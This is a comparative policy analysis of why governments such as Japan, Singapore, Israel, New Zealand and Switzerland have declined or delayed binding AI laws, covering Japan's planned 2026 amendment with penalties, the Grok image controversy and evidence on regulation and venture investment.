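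The ministries are now revising the guidelines' list of risks. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026) reports that the experts revising it met three times between August and October, and that officials kept the briefing papers secret each time. As with India's advisories, officials can change what they expect of companies quickly but with little outside scrutiny.

If something goes wrong, officials can investigate and then ask a company to change its behaviour. The council argued that a statutory duty disciplines companies at home and abroad even without a penalty. It also wanted the government to tell the public what it learned from serious incidents, which would put a company's reputation at risk. The Act doesn't mention naming companies, though it allows "other necessary measures".

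To add a commercial incentive, the council recommended government purchasing guidelines for AI, expecting that suppliers would make their systems safer to win contracts and that private buyers would copy the criteria. The Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, issued such guidelines for generative AI in May 2025. They give officials some influence over a company that wants to sell a chatbot to a ministry, but very little over one that earns its money from consumers.

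### The Grok images

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's social network X added a button that let users edit any image on the platform with Grok, its AI system. People soon used it to undress women in photographs. According to an analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's image generator produced as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour during one 24-hour period. In Japan, one user asked for a picture of an imperial princess in a bikini.

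X's Japanese subsidiary responded in early January by promising to permanently freeze the accounts of users who made or posted illegal content with Grok, and to work with the police, according to Tokyo Weekender. This held users responsible and left the tool unchanged. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, but NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy Is Another Example of the Need for International AI Regulation* (2026) pointed out that subscribers could still undress women in pictures. The first restriction on the edits themselves came on 14 January, when xAI said it had stopped users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

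Two days later, on 16 January, Japan's minister for AI strategy, Kimi Onoda, said that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no reply. She said she would consider "all possible options, including legal measures" if nothing improved (Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026)). Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that the next step might be guidance under the AI law.

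The images eventually became harder to make, as the Cabinet Office wanted, but there is little reason to credit the Act. X had announced its main restriction before Onoda revealed the request, and other governments had done more. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok the previous weekend, and Britain's Ofcom had opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act. Onoda's threat was also weaker than it sounded, because guidance was the strongest step the AI law allowed, and anything tougher would have needed another law. A company that had not answered a request could ignore guidance too.

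X's final settings show another disadvantage of relying on guidance. X blocked users worldwide from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but it blocked newly generated pictures of that kind only in countries where they are illegal. X therefore did more for a country with a clear ban than for one that had to work out whether a bikini picture breaks its laws on defamation, obscenity or personality rights.

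### Who follows guidance

Japanese officials have long used administrative guidance, in which they ask a company to do something they can't legally require. It is fast, avoids lawsuits, and lets officials adapt a request to one company's circumstances. A Japanese bank or telecoms company also has good reason to comply, because it will need the same ministry's approval or goodwill again.

But guidance has often worked because officials had some other power they could use against companies that refused. In 1965 Sumitomo Metals refused the trade ministry's request to cut steel production. The ministry threatened to limit its imports of coking coal, and the company eventually backed down. Since 1994 a law on administrative procedure has barred officials from treating a company unfavourably because it declined to follow guidance.

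The pandemic was a more recent test. In spring 2020 governors could ask businesses to close and publish the names of those that refused, but couldn't fine them. Most businesses complied. When Osaka named several pachinko gambling parlours that had stayed open, some reportedly attracted more customers. Less than a year later the Diet introduced fines for businesses that disobeyed orders to close or shorten their hours.

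Foreign AI developers are much less exposed to this kind of pressure because they need few Japanese licences and most of their investors and customers are elsewhere. The council knew that foreign companies supplied most of the generative AI used in Japan. It wanted rules to cover them explicitly, because exempting them would put Japanese companies at a disadvantage, and it suggested reaching them through their Japanese branches. The Act has no explicit provision on this, but lawmakers made clear in their discussions that they expected it to apply abroad, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. The Act has no penalties, however, so officials can only write to a foreign developer. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, warned the government in November 2026 that rules which did not reach foreign services would leave the burden on Japanese companies.

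### The 2026 amendment

The Act requires the government to review it in light of international trends and social and economic change, but sets no deadline. In July 2026 the cabinet promised a continual review in its second basic plan. A working group of seven experts began meeting on 28 October. Its members included Tonomura, Okada and Ikugai, who had raised the question of regulating frontier models in 2024. Much as in Australia, when the politics changed, the government could draw on people who already had ideas about binding rules.

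Members of the group thought Article 16 worked only partly. It covers infringements that have already happened, so it was unclear whether officials could ask for a report when there was only a risk of infringement. Sector laws apply mostly to the use of AI, leaving development and experiments largely unregulated. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) describes these discussions and the first draft that followed on 11 November.

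A week later, the group acknowledged in its outline that some companies had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports. The outline did not name the companies or identify the inquiries, so nobody outside the government can tell whether X was one of those companies. But this is much better evidence for changing course than India's government has offered, because it identifies a specific power that failed. It also contradicts the council's prediction that a duty without a penalty would have enough effect on companies.

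| | Act of 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Everyone who develops AI products or uses AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan, including foreign companies |
| Main duty | Cooperate with government measures | Take measures against serious dangers |
| Information | Officials can ask | Companies must report serious harm and answer official demands |
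| Strongest official step | Guidance and advice | A binding order |
| Penalties | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |

The new binding duties would apply only to a few powerful AI systems. They would cover cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. The council had found no existing law for a risk similar to the last of these. For other systems and other risks, including discrimination in hiring, the government would continue to rely on existing laws and guidelines.

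The penalties would be indirect, applying only to companies that disobeyed an official order. If a company offered Japanese users a model that was very good at hacking and did nothing to keep criminals from using it, the company would be breaking its legal duty but could not yet be punished. Officials would first recommend safeguards, then order them if necessary. The order would spell out what counts as adequate, so developers would not have to guess. However, a careless developer could wait for the order before spending anything on safety, and an attack might come first. Some members of the working group had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake.

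Companies disagreed about how far the law should go. Anthropic's Japanese arm told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient, and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted one evaluation to be valid in several countries. Google asked the government not to impose duties that companies must meet before release, and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. Japan's plan is a weak test of the British fear that developers would withhold their models, because the outline does not require approval before release, and developers would have little reason to leave a market of more than 120 million people over a duty to answer letters and report serious incidents.

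On 27 November a government panel outlined the bill, which the government hopes to finalise soon and submit to the Diet (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill includes on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), and up to a year in prison for individuals. The maximum fine is smaller than California's for a single violation and would have little effect on a large developer. The prison sentence might worry managers in Tokyo more than executives in San Francisco.

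The government still wants Japan to use much more AI. In July the Diet eased restrictions on using personal data to develop it, while strengthening safeguards against misuse. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reported on 5 December that the government would review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make room for AI. Ministers evidently see no contradiction between making room for AI and penalties for frontier providers. There is little contradiction, because a rule that requires a human to inspect a bridge has different benefits and drawbacks from one that requires a developer to report a cyberattack.

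Enforcement abroad remains the hardest problem, because a developer with no presence in Japan could ignore an order as easily as it can now ignore guidance. Members of the working group also asked what to do about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes without knowing who made them. Even if the developer obeyed an order to add safeguards, copies already downloaded would not change.

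## Smaller states: uncertainty and limited capacity as reasons to wait

Singapore, Israel, New Zealand and Switzerland have about 30 million people between them, a quarter of Japan's population, and depend on frontier models from abroad. All four governments decided against a general AI law, at least for now. In their official documents, they mostly cite innovation, existing law and uncertainty about the technology rather than their own weak position, even though large developers could easily ignore markets of this size.

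Uncertainty here can be technical, meaning that people don't know what AI systems will do or which safeguards work, or ethical, meaning that society doesn't agree on what to forbid. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead mother. Testing can help to answer the technical question of whether the chatbot will give a grieving person dangerous advice, but it can't settle the ethical question of whether a company should be free to sell such a chatbot at all.

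### Singapore: testing first

In April 2023 He Ting Ru, an opposition member of parliament, asked Singapore's government when it expected to regulate AI. The Ministry of Communications and Information gave no date and described voluntary tools instead (MCI, 2023). That July the ministry ruled out a one-size-fits-all approach and said it could not "anticipate every risk out there" (MCI, 2023).

Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, acknowledged in November that his government knew no more about AI than the industry did, and said that Singapore needed experience with the technology to regulate it wisely (Goh, 2023, *While unknowns in AI remain, S'pore must gain experience*). In February 2024, Denise Wong of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency in charge of digital strategy, said, "We are not looking at regulation". She wanted companies to feel comfortable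 and free to innovate.

Simon Chesterman of AI Singapore, the main government AI programme, gave the small-state version of the innovation argument in Eco-Business' *Singapore embraces AI to solve everyday problems*. He said that under-regulating exposes citizens to risk, while over-regulating might drive innovation elsewhere.

While it waited, Singapore published voluntary Model AI Governance Frameworks for companies, the first in 2019, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. It also built AI Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems. A bank could use it to check whether its loan model rejects one ethnic group more often than another, and then answer a list of questions about who supervises the model. The bank decides whether to share the results. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority says that Huawei's tests with the toolkit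 revealed racial bias in data.

In a newer scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, independent firms do the testing. According to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the national AI strategy, the sandbox had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026, and officials had turned the lessons into a public testing guide. This is evidence that Singapore used the time to learn. But 30 applications is a small sample, and companies that volunteer for testing probably have less to hide than those that don't. Because the sandbox tests applications rather than models, it also shows more about how a hospital's chatbot behaves than about what other people could do with the underlying model.

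#### The laws it did pass

In October 2024 Singapore's parliament banned certain deepfakes of election candidates. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information presented the bill as protection against digitally manipulated content, including AI-generated misinformation (*New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections*, 2024). The law was in force by late January 2025, ahead of that year's general election (The Star, *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads*, 2025).

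The ban runs from the formal calling of an election until the polls close. It covers realistic content that shows candidates saying or doing something they never said or did. Officials can order a platform to take such a video down, and a platform that refuses risks a fine of up to S$1 million.

The Parliament of Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) deals usefully with technical uncertainty in two ways. It applies to "digitally generated or manipulated content", which covers crude edits as well as the output of the newest models, so the definition won't go out of date when the models change. It also relies on candidates, who know what happened, rather than on software that can detect deepfakes. A candidate can declare that a video is false, and one who knowingly lies in that declaration commits an offence.

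For most other harms the government relies on general law. In October 2025 the ministry told parliament that many AI risks "are covered by broad legislation", and MDDI (2025) names the Workplace Fairness Act as one example. But that act was not yet in force, so the government, like India's, was citing a protection that workers did not yet have. Nine months later, when a member asked about automated hiring decisions, the ministry cited the same act and called it "upcoming".

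#### A review without a date

In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok over sexualised images, Cai Yinzhou, another member of parliament, asked whether Singapore would require content filters and watermarks. The ministry replied in MDDI (2026) that testing standards and technical solutions "are still developing". This uncertainty was narrower than the one MCI had described in 2023, because the harm was obvious and only the remedy was in doubt. India faced the same doubt that month and legislated anyway, requiring permanent markers "where technically feasible". A duty with this wording becomes stricter as the technology improves, though companies will argue about what is feasible.

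The government's position began to soften in May, when it promised in its strategy update to keep "assessing the need for horizontal AI legislation". It said it would not hesitate to legislate "where necessary and effective", though it had found it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. In July Alex Yeo, a member of parliament, asked what thresholds would trigger regulation. The answer, MDDI (2026), gives no thresholds, only factors: how people use the system, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. The government would act if existing measures were inadequate "and a suitable response can be designed". Like Britain's 2024 conditions, these criteria leave the decision entirely to ministers.

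The ministry said it likes guidelines because, although they may not be binding at first, they give regulators feedback for later policy. On this view soft law is a trial run for binding law, which is a better argument than saying soft law is enough.

Josephine Teo, the digital minister, still emphasised uncertainty, saying in July that the safety problems of AI agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). In September she compared AI with civil aviation, which relies on thousands of standards and regulations to keep people safe, and wrote that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that she thought the practical work had to begin immediately. Because airlines cannot opt out of aviation rules, the comparison implies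 that AI will eventually need binding law.

After news of the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, members of Singapore's parliament asked what the government was doing about AI agents. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, replied on 7 October 2026 that officials were "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks" for more autonomous systems (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The ministry had given parliament almost exactly the same sentence a year earlier. The review had produced the voluntary framework for agents between the two statements, but the repetition suggests that it had no deadline.

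A week later IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents and a scheme to accredit testing firms, among other measures described in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A later law could build on the accreditation scheme, because a legal duty to have a system tested means little if any consultant can claim to be a qualified tester.

### Israel: a policy addressed to ministries

Israel's innovation minister, Ofir Akunis, endorsed the country's first policy on AI regulation and ethics on 13 December 2023. According to *Israel's AI Policy 2023*, an English summary, the ministry wanted to "foster responsible AI innovation in the private sector". It acknowledged risks including discrimination, lack of human oversight, privacy and unclear accountability. Regulation was to be specific to each industry, according to *Israel*, an account by the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande. The same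 account explains that the document is guidance for government ministries, so companies did not have to change anything.

The policy favours soft tools, such as standards, guidance and supervised trials, and lets each regulator choose among them. A bank regulator might issue binding instructions on credit models while the health ministry only publishes advice. This suits a government unsure about the technology, because a regulator can correct a mistake in its own field without waiting for parliament.

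It also suits an economy that depends on technology companies. High-tech produces 18% of Israel's GDP, nearly twice its share in the United States, according to IAPP's *Proactive caution*. A rule that slowed the industry by a given percentage would therefore cost Israel a larger share of its GDP than it would cost most countries. This makes the innovation argument stronger in Israel than in Britain or Australia, but only against rules that slow the industry.

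In a critique of the policy, Tachlith calls the decision "rational and understandable" but says it puts innovation and entrepreneurship above other values. It also warns of incoherent policy where fields overlap. If a health insurer's chatbot gives medical advice, for example, the health, insurance and privacy authorities could each apply a different tool to the same product, or each leave it to the others.

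The policy was only as effective as the older laws it relied on, and Israel strengthened one of them. Since August 2025, an amended privacy law has let the regulator impose much larger fines. That helps people whose personal data a developer misuses, but not people harmed by a model that leaks no data.

### New Zealand: adopting AI instead of building it

New Zealand's cabinet agreed in mid-2024 to a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based" approach to AI. The cabinet paper came from Judith Collins, the minister responsible for technology. She preferred not to pass a separate AI act but to use and update existing laws, most of which apply regardless of technology. The government worried mainly that New Zealanders were slow to adopt AI. It raised this concern again in its first national AI strategy, subtitled *Investing with Confidence* and published in July 2025, which included an estimate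 that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038.

Like the Productivity Commission's figure in Australia, that figure measures the value of the technology, not the cost of regulating it. The strategy also poses a problem for the innovation argument, because the government planned for New Zealand to gain mainly by adopting foreign models rather than building its own. A safety law cannot drive frontier research out of a country that has no frontier developers. Such a country could still lose access to foreign models, as British ministers fear, or its companies could adopt AI more slowly if the rules for users were burdensome. Neither risk is a reason to reject a light duty such as telling customers that they are talking to a machine.

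Distrust may do more than regulation to keep New Zealanders from using AI. In a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, only about a third of New Zealanders were willing to trust AI, and 81% thought it needed regulation. The government responded with guidance for businesses on using AI responsibly. Japan's advisers had started from similar worries about low use and low trust, but concluded that their country needed a statute.

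New Zealand nevertheless has binding rules on one use of AI, because its privacy commissioner can issue codes with legal force. In 2024 a supermarket chain tested facial recognition in 25 shops to spot people it had banned for violence or theft. The commissioner, who monitored the trial, reported in June 2025 that the cameras had made about 226 million scans and raised 1,742 alerts, and that staff had approached the wrong person in a few cases. He found that the trial complied with the law, but only because of safeguards such as deleting most images almost immediately. Later that year he issued a code requiring all organisations that use biometric technology to show that it is effective and proportionate and to tell people about it.

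This is a better model for acting under technical uncertainty than a purely voluntary sandbox, because the regulator learned from a trial with real customers and a binding rule followed within months. Its weakness is that a company that ignores an official notice to comply risks a fine of at most NZ$10,000, although people who were harmed can seek far more in damages from a tribunal.

### Switzerland and the Council of Europe convention

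Switzerland rejected an equivalent of the EU AI Act but promised some binding changes. On 12 February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, amend Swiss law accordingly and continue work on rules for sectors such as healthcare and transport (Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025)). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU.

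*Artificial Intelligence*, from the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM), lists the government's three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a location for innovation, protecting fundamental rights "including economic freedom", and increasing public trust. Amendments were to be sector-specific wherever possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The government wanted fewer and narrower rules than the EU, and did not cite uncertainty or a lack of staff as a reason.

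#### What the convention requires

The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also provide for risk and impact assessments and for ways to challenge decisions. Each country can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national security or defence. No court enforces it, and its members review one another's progress at a regular conference.

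If a Swiss canton uses AI to decide who gets welfare payments, the convention requires Switzerland to ensure that someone assesses the risks and that a rejected applicant can contest the result. It places no duty on the American company whose model the canton uses. The law firm Bär & Karrer's *No Swiss AI Act* explains that the convention does not directly bind private parties or give anyone a claim in court, so its effect on companies depends on what the Swiss parliament enacts.

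Signing the convention is weak evidence that a government is willing to regulate. Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all signed it while declining to pass a general AI law with penalties. Switzerland signed in March 2025 and, unlike the others, connected the treaty to a timetable for domestic law.

Switzerland's justice ministry was to prepare draft amendments for public consultation by the end of 2026, covering transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. After the consultation, the government must send a bill to parliament, and opponents of the resulting law can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days. Binding changes are therefore probably years away. Switzerland is delaying the amendments more than declining to make them, because it has committed to legislating and set a date for the first step.

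Switzerland, unlike New Zealand and Singapore, has neighbours with a binding AI law, which is part of the reason it can wait to pass its own. A Swiss company that sells AI products in Germany or France has to comply with the EU AI Act anyway, and may find it cheaper to sell the same product at home than to make a separate version.

### Ethical uncertainty is rarely the reason

Singapore's ministers spoke of risks they could not predict and standards that were not ready, while Israel, New Zealand and Switzerland put more weight on innovation. None of the four governments gave society's lack of agreement on what to forbid as a main official reason. In 2023 Lee Hsien Loong said that a machine as intelligent as a person would raise profound questions, but he was talking about a distant possibility, not explaining why Singapore had no AI law.

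One explanation is that people already agree that the harms these governments discuss most are wrong. Singapore's parliament, for example, did not need to be convinced that faking a candidate's speech is dishonest. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* supports this, finding that prohibitions concern what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Legislators need very little new moral argument to forbid fraud committed with AI, but to forbid a capability they must decide that nobody should have it, even for good purposes.

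Technical uncertainty is also a more convenient reason to wait than public disagreement, because ministers can leave unsettled science to experts. If they say instead that the public disagrees about AI companions for children, or about facial recognition by the police, they will probably have to hold that debate.

The convention also lacks a list of banned uses like the EU's. Each country must consider for itself whether some uses are so incompatible with human rights that they need a ban or a moratorium. This made agreement possible among governments with very different views, but joining the treaty does not settle what a country will forbid.

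Moral disagreement would be a weak reason to wait, because more time and testing do not remove it. Britain had no consensus on research using human embryos after the first birth through in vitro fertilisation in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which proposed in 1984 that researchers should not keep an embryo alive beyond 14 days. Some of its members opposed any research on embryos. Parliament still adopted the limit in 1990 and created a regulator to enforce it. The disagreement continued, but laboratories knew what research the law allowed. A government that thinks AI raises unresolved moral questions could also begin by appointing a committee to propose limits.

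### Is a shortage of experts a reason to have no law?

Governments seldom say that they have no AI law because they lack the staff or money to enforce one. They have good reason not to, since saying so would tell companies that nobody is checking. Lee's admission that his government knew no more than the industry was unusually candid, and it came from one of the richest countries.

Rwanda, a low-income country, comes closer to citing limited capacity as a reason. In 2023 it adopted a National AI Policy instead of a law, relying on ethical guidelines and planning to train its regulators to understand AI. But Rwanda treats limited capacity as a problem to solve, not as an argument against ever legislating. The capacity argument is therefore more common in discussions about poorer countries than in the reasons their governments give.

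Kenya and Nigeria also have limited capacity, but they have drawn the opposite conclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* reports that they are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions it covers. According to press reports in January 2026, a Nigerian bill would let regulators suspend unsafe systems and fine a provider up to 10 million naira, about $7,000, or 2% of its annual revenue in Nigeria. Singapore's income per person is roughly forty times Kenya's, yet it has chosen a lighter approach. Capacity does not determine what a government decides, although drafting a demanding law is much easier than enforcing one.

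Nigeria has some experience of enforcement. In July 2024 its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users' data, after an investigation of more than three years. Meta warned in court papers that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and both services stayed. A state with few specialists can win a case against a large foreign company, at least if it has more than 200 million people and the duty is simple. But the investigation took long enough for several generations of AI models to be replaced, and establishing what a company did with personal data is easier than working out what a hacker could do with a model.

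#### Duties that need few experts

How much expertise a law requires depends on what it asks the state to do:

| Duty on the company | What the state must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Use the product and look |
| Name a local representative who answers for the company | Keep a register |
| Report serious incidents | Read the reports and warn those at risk |
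| Hand over evaluations that another government already requires | Check that the documents are complete and describe the model on sale |
| Pass a test that the state itself runs | Employ specialists and pay for computing power whenever a new model appears |

Only the last of these is clearly beyond a small ministry. Suppose it hires five specialists, and a proper evaluation keeps three of them busy for two months. The team has 60 working months a year and each evaluation uses six, so it can evaluate at most ten models a year. The four companies in GovAI's study of delayed releases brought out 375 models in eight years, or about 47 a year. The ministry would have to ignore nearly four-fifths of them, even before counting models from China.

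Low capacity is thus a good reason not to copy the whole EU AI Act, but a poor reason not to pass a short law. A short law still needs somebody to act on what companies send in. Even Australia, a much richer country, was slow to notice OpenAI's email about the breach. A reporting duty doesn't need a laboratory, but it does need an office with a published address and a person on call.

A simple law also has drawbacks. Rules that are easy to check can reward companies for filling in forms, and they do little about a dangerous model whose developer fills in every form correctly. A government might then record a risk and wrongly believe it had dealt with it.

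#### Borrowing other countries' assessments

Drug regulation shows how a small state can use work it could not do itself. The World Health Organization assesses some drugs and, with the manufacturer's consent, shares its full reports with national regulators, who aim to decide within 90 days. Each country still makes its own decision without repeating the laboratory work.

AI has no equivalent arrangement yet. Much of what the EU, the United States and Britain learn about frontier models is confidential, so a regulator in Nairobi can read the published summaries but has no right to see the rest.

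Relying on the EU to protect everyone is also risky because it is unclear how far its rules reach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* describes a disagreement among researchers on this point. Some think a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full safety documents only to European customers, because producing the documents is cheap compared with building the model. Others think the safety measures in the EU's code of practice are part of the model itself, and that making a weaker version for other markets would cost too much.

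Both views may be right about different things. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, Kenyans probably get that protection without any Kenyan law, but not the evaluation that shows how well it works. A Kenyan law could close much of this gap by requiring developers to give the local regulator whatever safety documents they give the EU, under the same confidentiality terms. Since the documents already exist, this would be little extra work for developers and a weak excuse for withdrawing.

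Assessments borrowed from another country still cover only the questions that country chose to study. In 2025 government AI institutes, including those of Singapore and Kenya, jointly tested language models in ten languages, one of them Swahili, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An evaluation done only in English would have missed this. Poorer states also have little influence over the standards they would borrow. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention, of which five were Latin American and none was African.

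Singapore can afford its own means of detection and wants to have them. AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) takes its title from Tan Kiat How's remarks on defending against AI cyber threats. The delay before Australia learned of the Medicare breach gave him good reason to say this. A country that cannot afford its own means of detection can pool its testing with others, as in the ten-language exercise. If it relies on EU evaluations alone, it must accept the EU's timetable, including any delays.

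## Comparing the cases: did the stated reasons hold up?

Ten national governments have openly declined, at least for a time, to pass a general AI law with penalties.

| Government | Main stated reason | What filled the gap | What prompted any change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rigid rules would slow innovation, and existing regulators know their fields | Sector regulators and voluntary testing | More capable models and hacking by AI agents | Frontier bill promised in 2024 but not introduced |
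| United States (federal) | Innovation and the race with China | State laws, court rulings and voluntary testing | Models that are very good at hacking | No binding federal safety duty on developers, three proposals in Congress |
| India | Economic growth, then the adequacy of existing law | Amended IT Rules and court orders | Cyber risks and American limits on access to models | Law in preparation, consultation paper overdue |
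| Australia | Investment and the adequacy of existing law | Voluntary guidance and a safety institute | Disputes over data centres and copyright, then the Medicare breach | Bill planned for early 2027 |
| Canada | Economic benefits, and the difficulty of acting alone | Voluntary code and public research | No change | Lapsed AI bill not replaced |
| Japan | Companies would overreact to penalties | A statute without penalties, and guidelines | Companies that did not cooperate with inquiries | Amendment with penalties outlined |
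| Singapore | Unsettled technology | Testing tools and a narrow law on election deepfakes | AI agents | Need for a general law under review, no date |
| Israel | Innovation in the private sector | Policy for ministries and a stronger privacy law | No change | No general AI law |
| New Zealand | Faster adoption, and the adequacy of existing law | Guidance and a binding code on biometrics | No change | No general AI law |
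| Switzerland | Innovation, alongside the protection of rights | Existing law, and the EU AI Act for exporters | The Council of Europe convention | Draft amendments due by the end of 2026 |

Nearly all ten governments cited innovation, and most also said existing law was adequate. Several then adopted binding rules on a single problem, such as deepfakes or facial recognition, while declining a general law. Australia and Japan, which have the most detailed plans for change, would place duties mainly on frontier developers. Neither plan would do much for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool. None of the ten yet has a national law in force requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release.

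Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they are not a representative sample, because all ten governments explained their refusals in public and nine of the countries are rich. The governments also influence one another. India, Australia and Japan all turned towards binding rules between June and November 2026, when they faced the same new models and news of AI agents breaking into websites. This timing makes it hard to attribute their shifts to purely national causes.

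A better test would compare these countries with similar ones that legislated. South Korea is the obvious candidate, but its AI Basic Act took effect only in January 2026, and its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Venture funding after the GDPR

The best evidence on whether technology laws drive away investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that limits how organisations collect and use personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

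In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied venture capital investment in young companies. They compared the change in EU deals after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 with the change in American deals over the same period. If deals fell by 10% in the EU and rose by 10% in the United States, this method would attribute the whole gap to the GDPR, on the assumption that the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel. The data cover 97,717 deals between 2014 and 2019, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025).

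| Change in EU deals relative to US deals | Monthly number of deals | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| Deals led by US investors | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| Deals by EU investors | −13.0%, not statistically significant | −4.5%, not statistically significant |

The researchers estimate that the EU lost about $1.6 billion of American investment a year. EU venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP, so the loss was roughly a twentieth of the total. The decline was steepest for new start-ups and those that depended on data. A privacy law should affect data businesses most, so this pattern makes it more likely that the GDPR was a cause.

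*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, also found that deals fell, but much less between the law's adoption and its enforcement than after enforcement began. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027, so it may be too early to conclude that the Act has not harmed investment.

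These results call for caution for several reasons. The method counts anything else that affected only one side of the Atlantic as an effect of the GDPR. For example, a large cut in American corporate tax took effect in January 2018 and could have kept some money in the United States. The pullback also eased over time, as American investors adapted by joining more European-led deals. Two of the researchers acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

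Losing a deal also doesn't necessarily mean losing an innovation. If a start-up planned to sell people's location data without asking them, its failure to raise money might mean that the law worked. Venture funding measures what investors expect to earn, but not the value of privacy to everyone else.

Weaker enforcement can reduce investment too. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) examined parts of the United States where the authorities reduced their policing of monopolies and cartels. Annual venture investment per start-up there fell by about $683,000, or 27% of the average. One plausible explanation is that investors avoid start-ups that a dominant company can drive out of business. The effect of regulation on investment therefore depends on what the rule does, which ministers leave out when they say only that "regulation" deters investors.

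### What is known about the AI Act

Nobody can yet measure most of the AI Act's costs, because its high-risk duties are not in force. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it forecast that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on checks, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission wanted the law and made the forecast itself. A small company with one product would also have few sales to spread its fixed costs over.

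In November 2025 the Commission estimated that its proposed changes to several digital laws, including the AI Act, would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In doing so, it officially admitted that EU rules had become more burdensome than necessary. But the estimate also covers data and cybersecurity law, so it does not show how much of the burden came from the AI Act.

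*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) looked at patents instead of investment, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. It found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR or the AI Act. AI patent applications from the EU grew by 98%, compared with 79% for the United States. In a separate comparison, the UK, which had left the EU, had growth of 51%, compared with 87% for the EU.

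These figures are very weak evidence of the AI Act's effect. The researchers measure that effect from the Commission's proposal in April 2021, three years before the EU adopted the law, and their "after" period is 2021 alone. Many of that year's applications must have come from research that began before the proposal. Companies may have anticipated the law, as the researchers argue, but none had yet had to comply with it.

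Their results for the GDPR are more useful, though ambiguous. EU patents in privacy technology grew by 23% after the law, compared with 47% in the US. When the researchers counted only patents with applicants or inventors from several countries, which they treat as a sign of quality, the EU figure was higher, at 71% to 44%. But this filter may partly measure cross-border teamwork, which EU research funding encourages.

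Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between EU and US spending on research and development, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. They measure regulation with an index of product market rules, which covers matters such as barriers to starting a business and state ownership. The index does not measure how strict a country's privacy or AI laws are, so the estimate does not rule out a larger effect from those laws.

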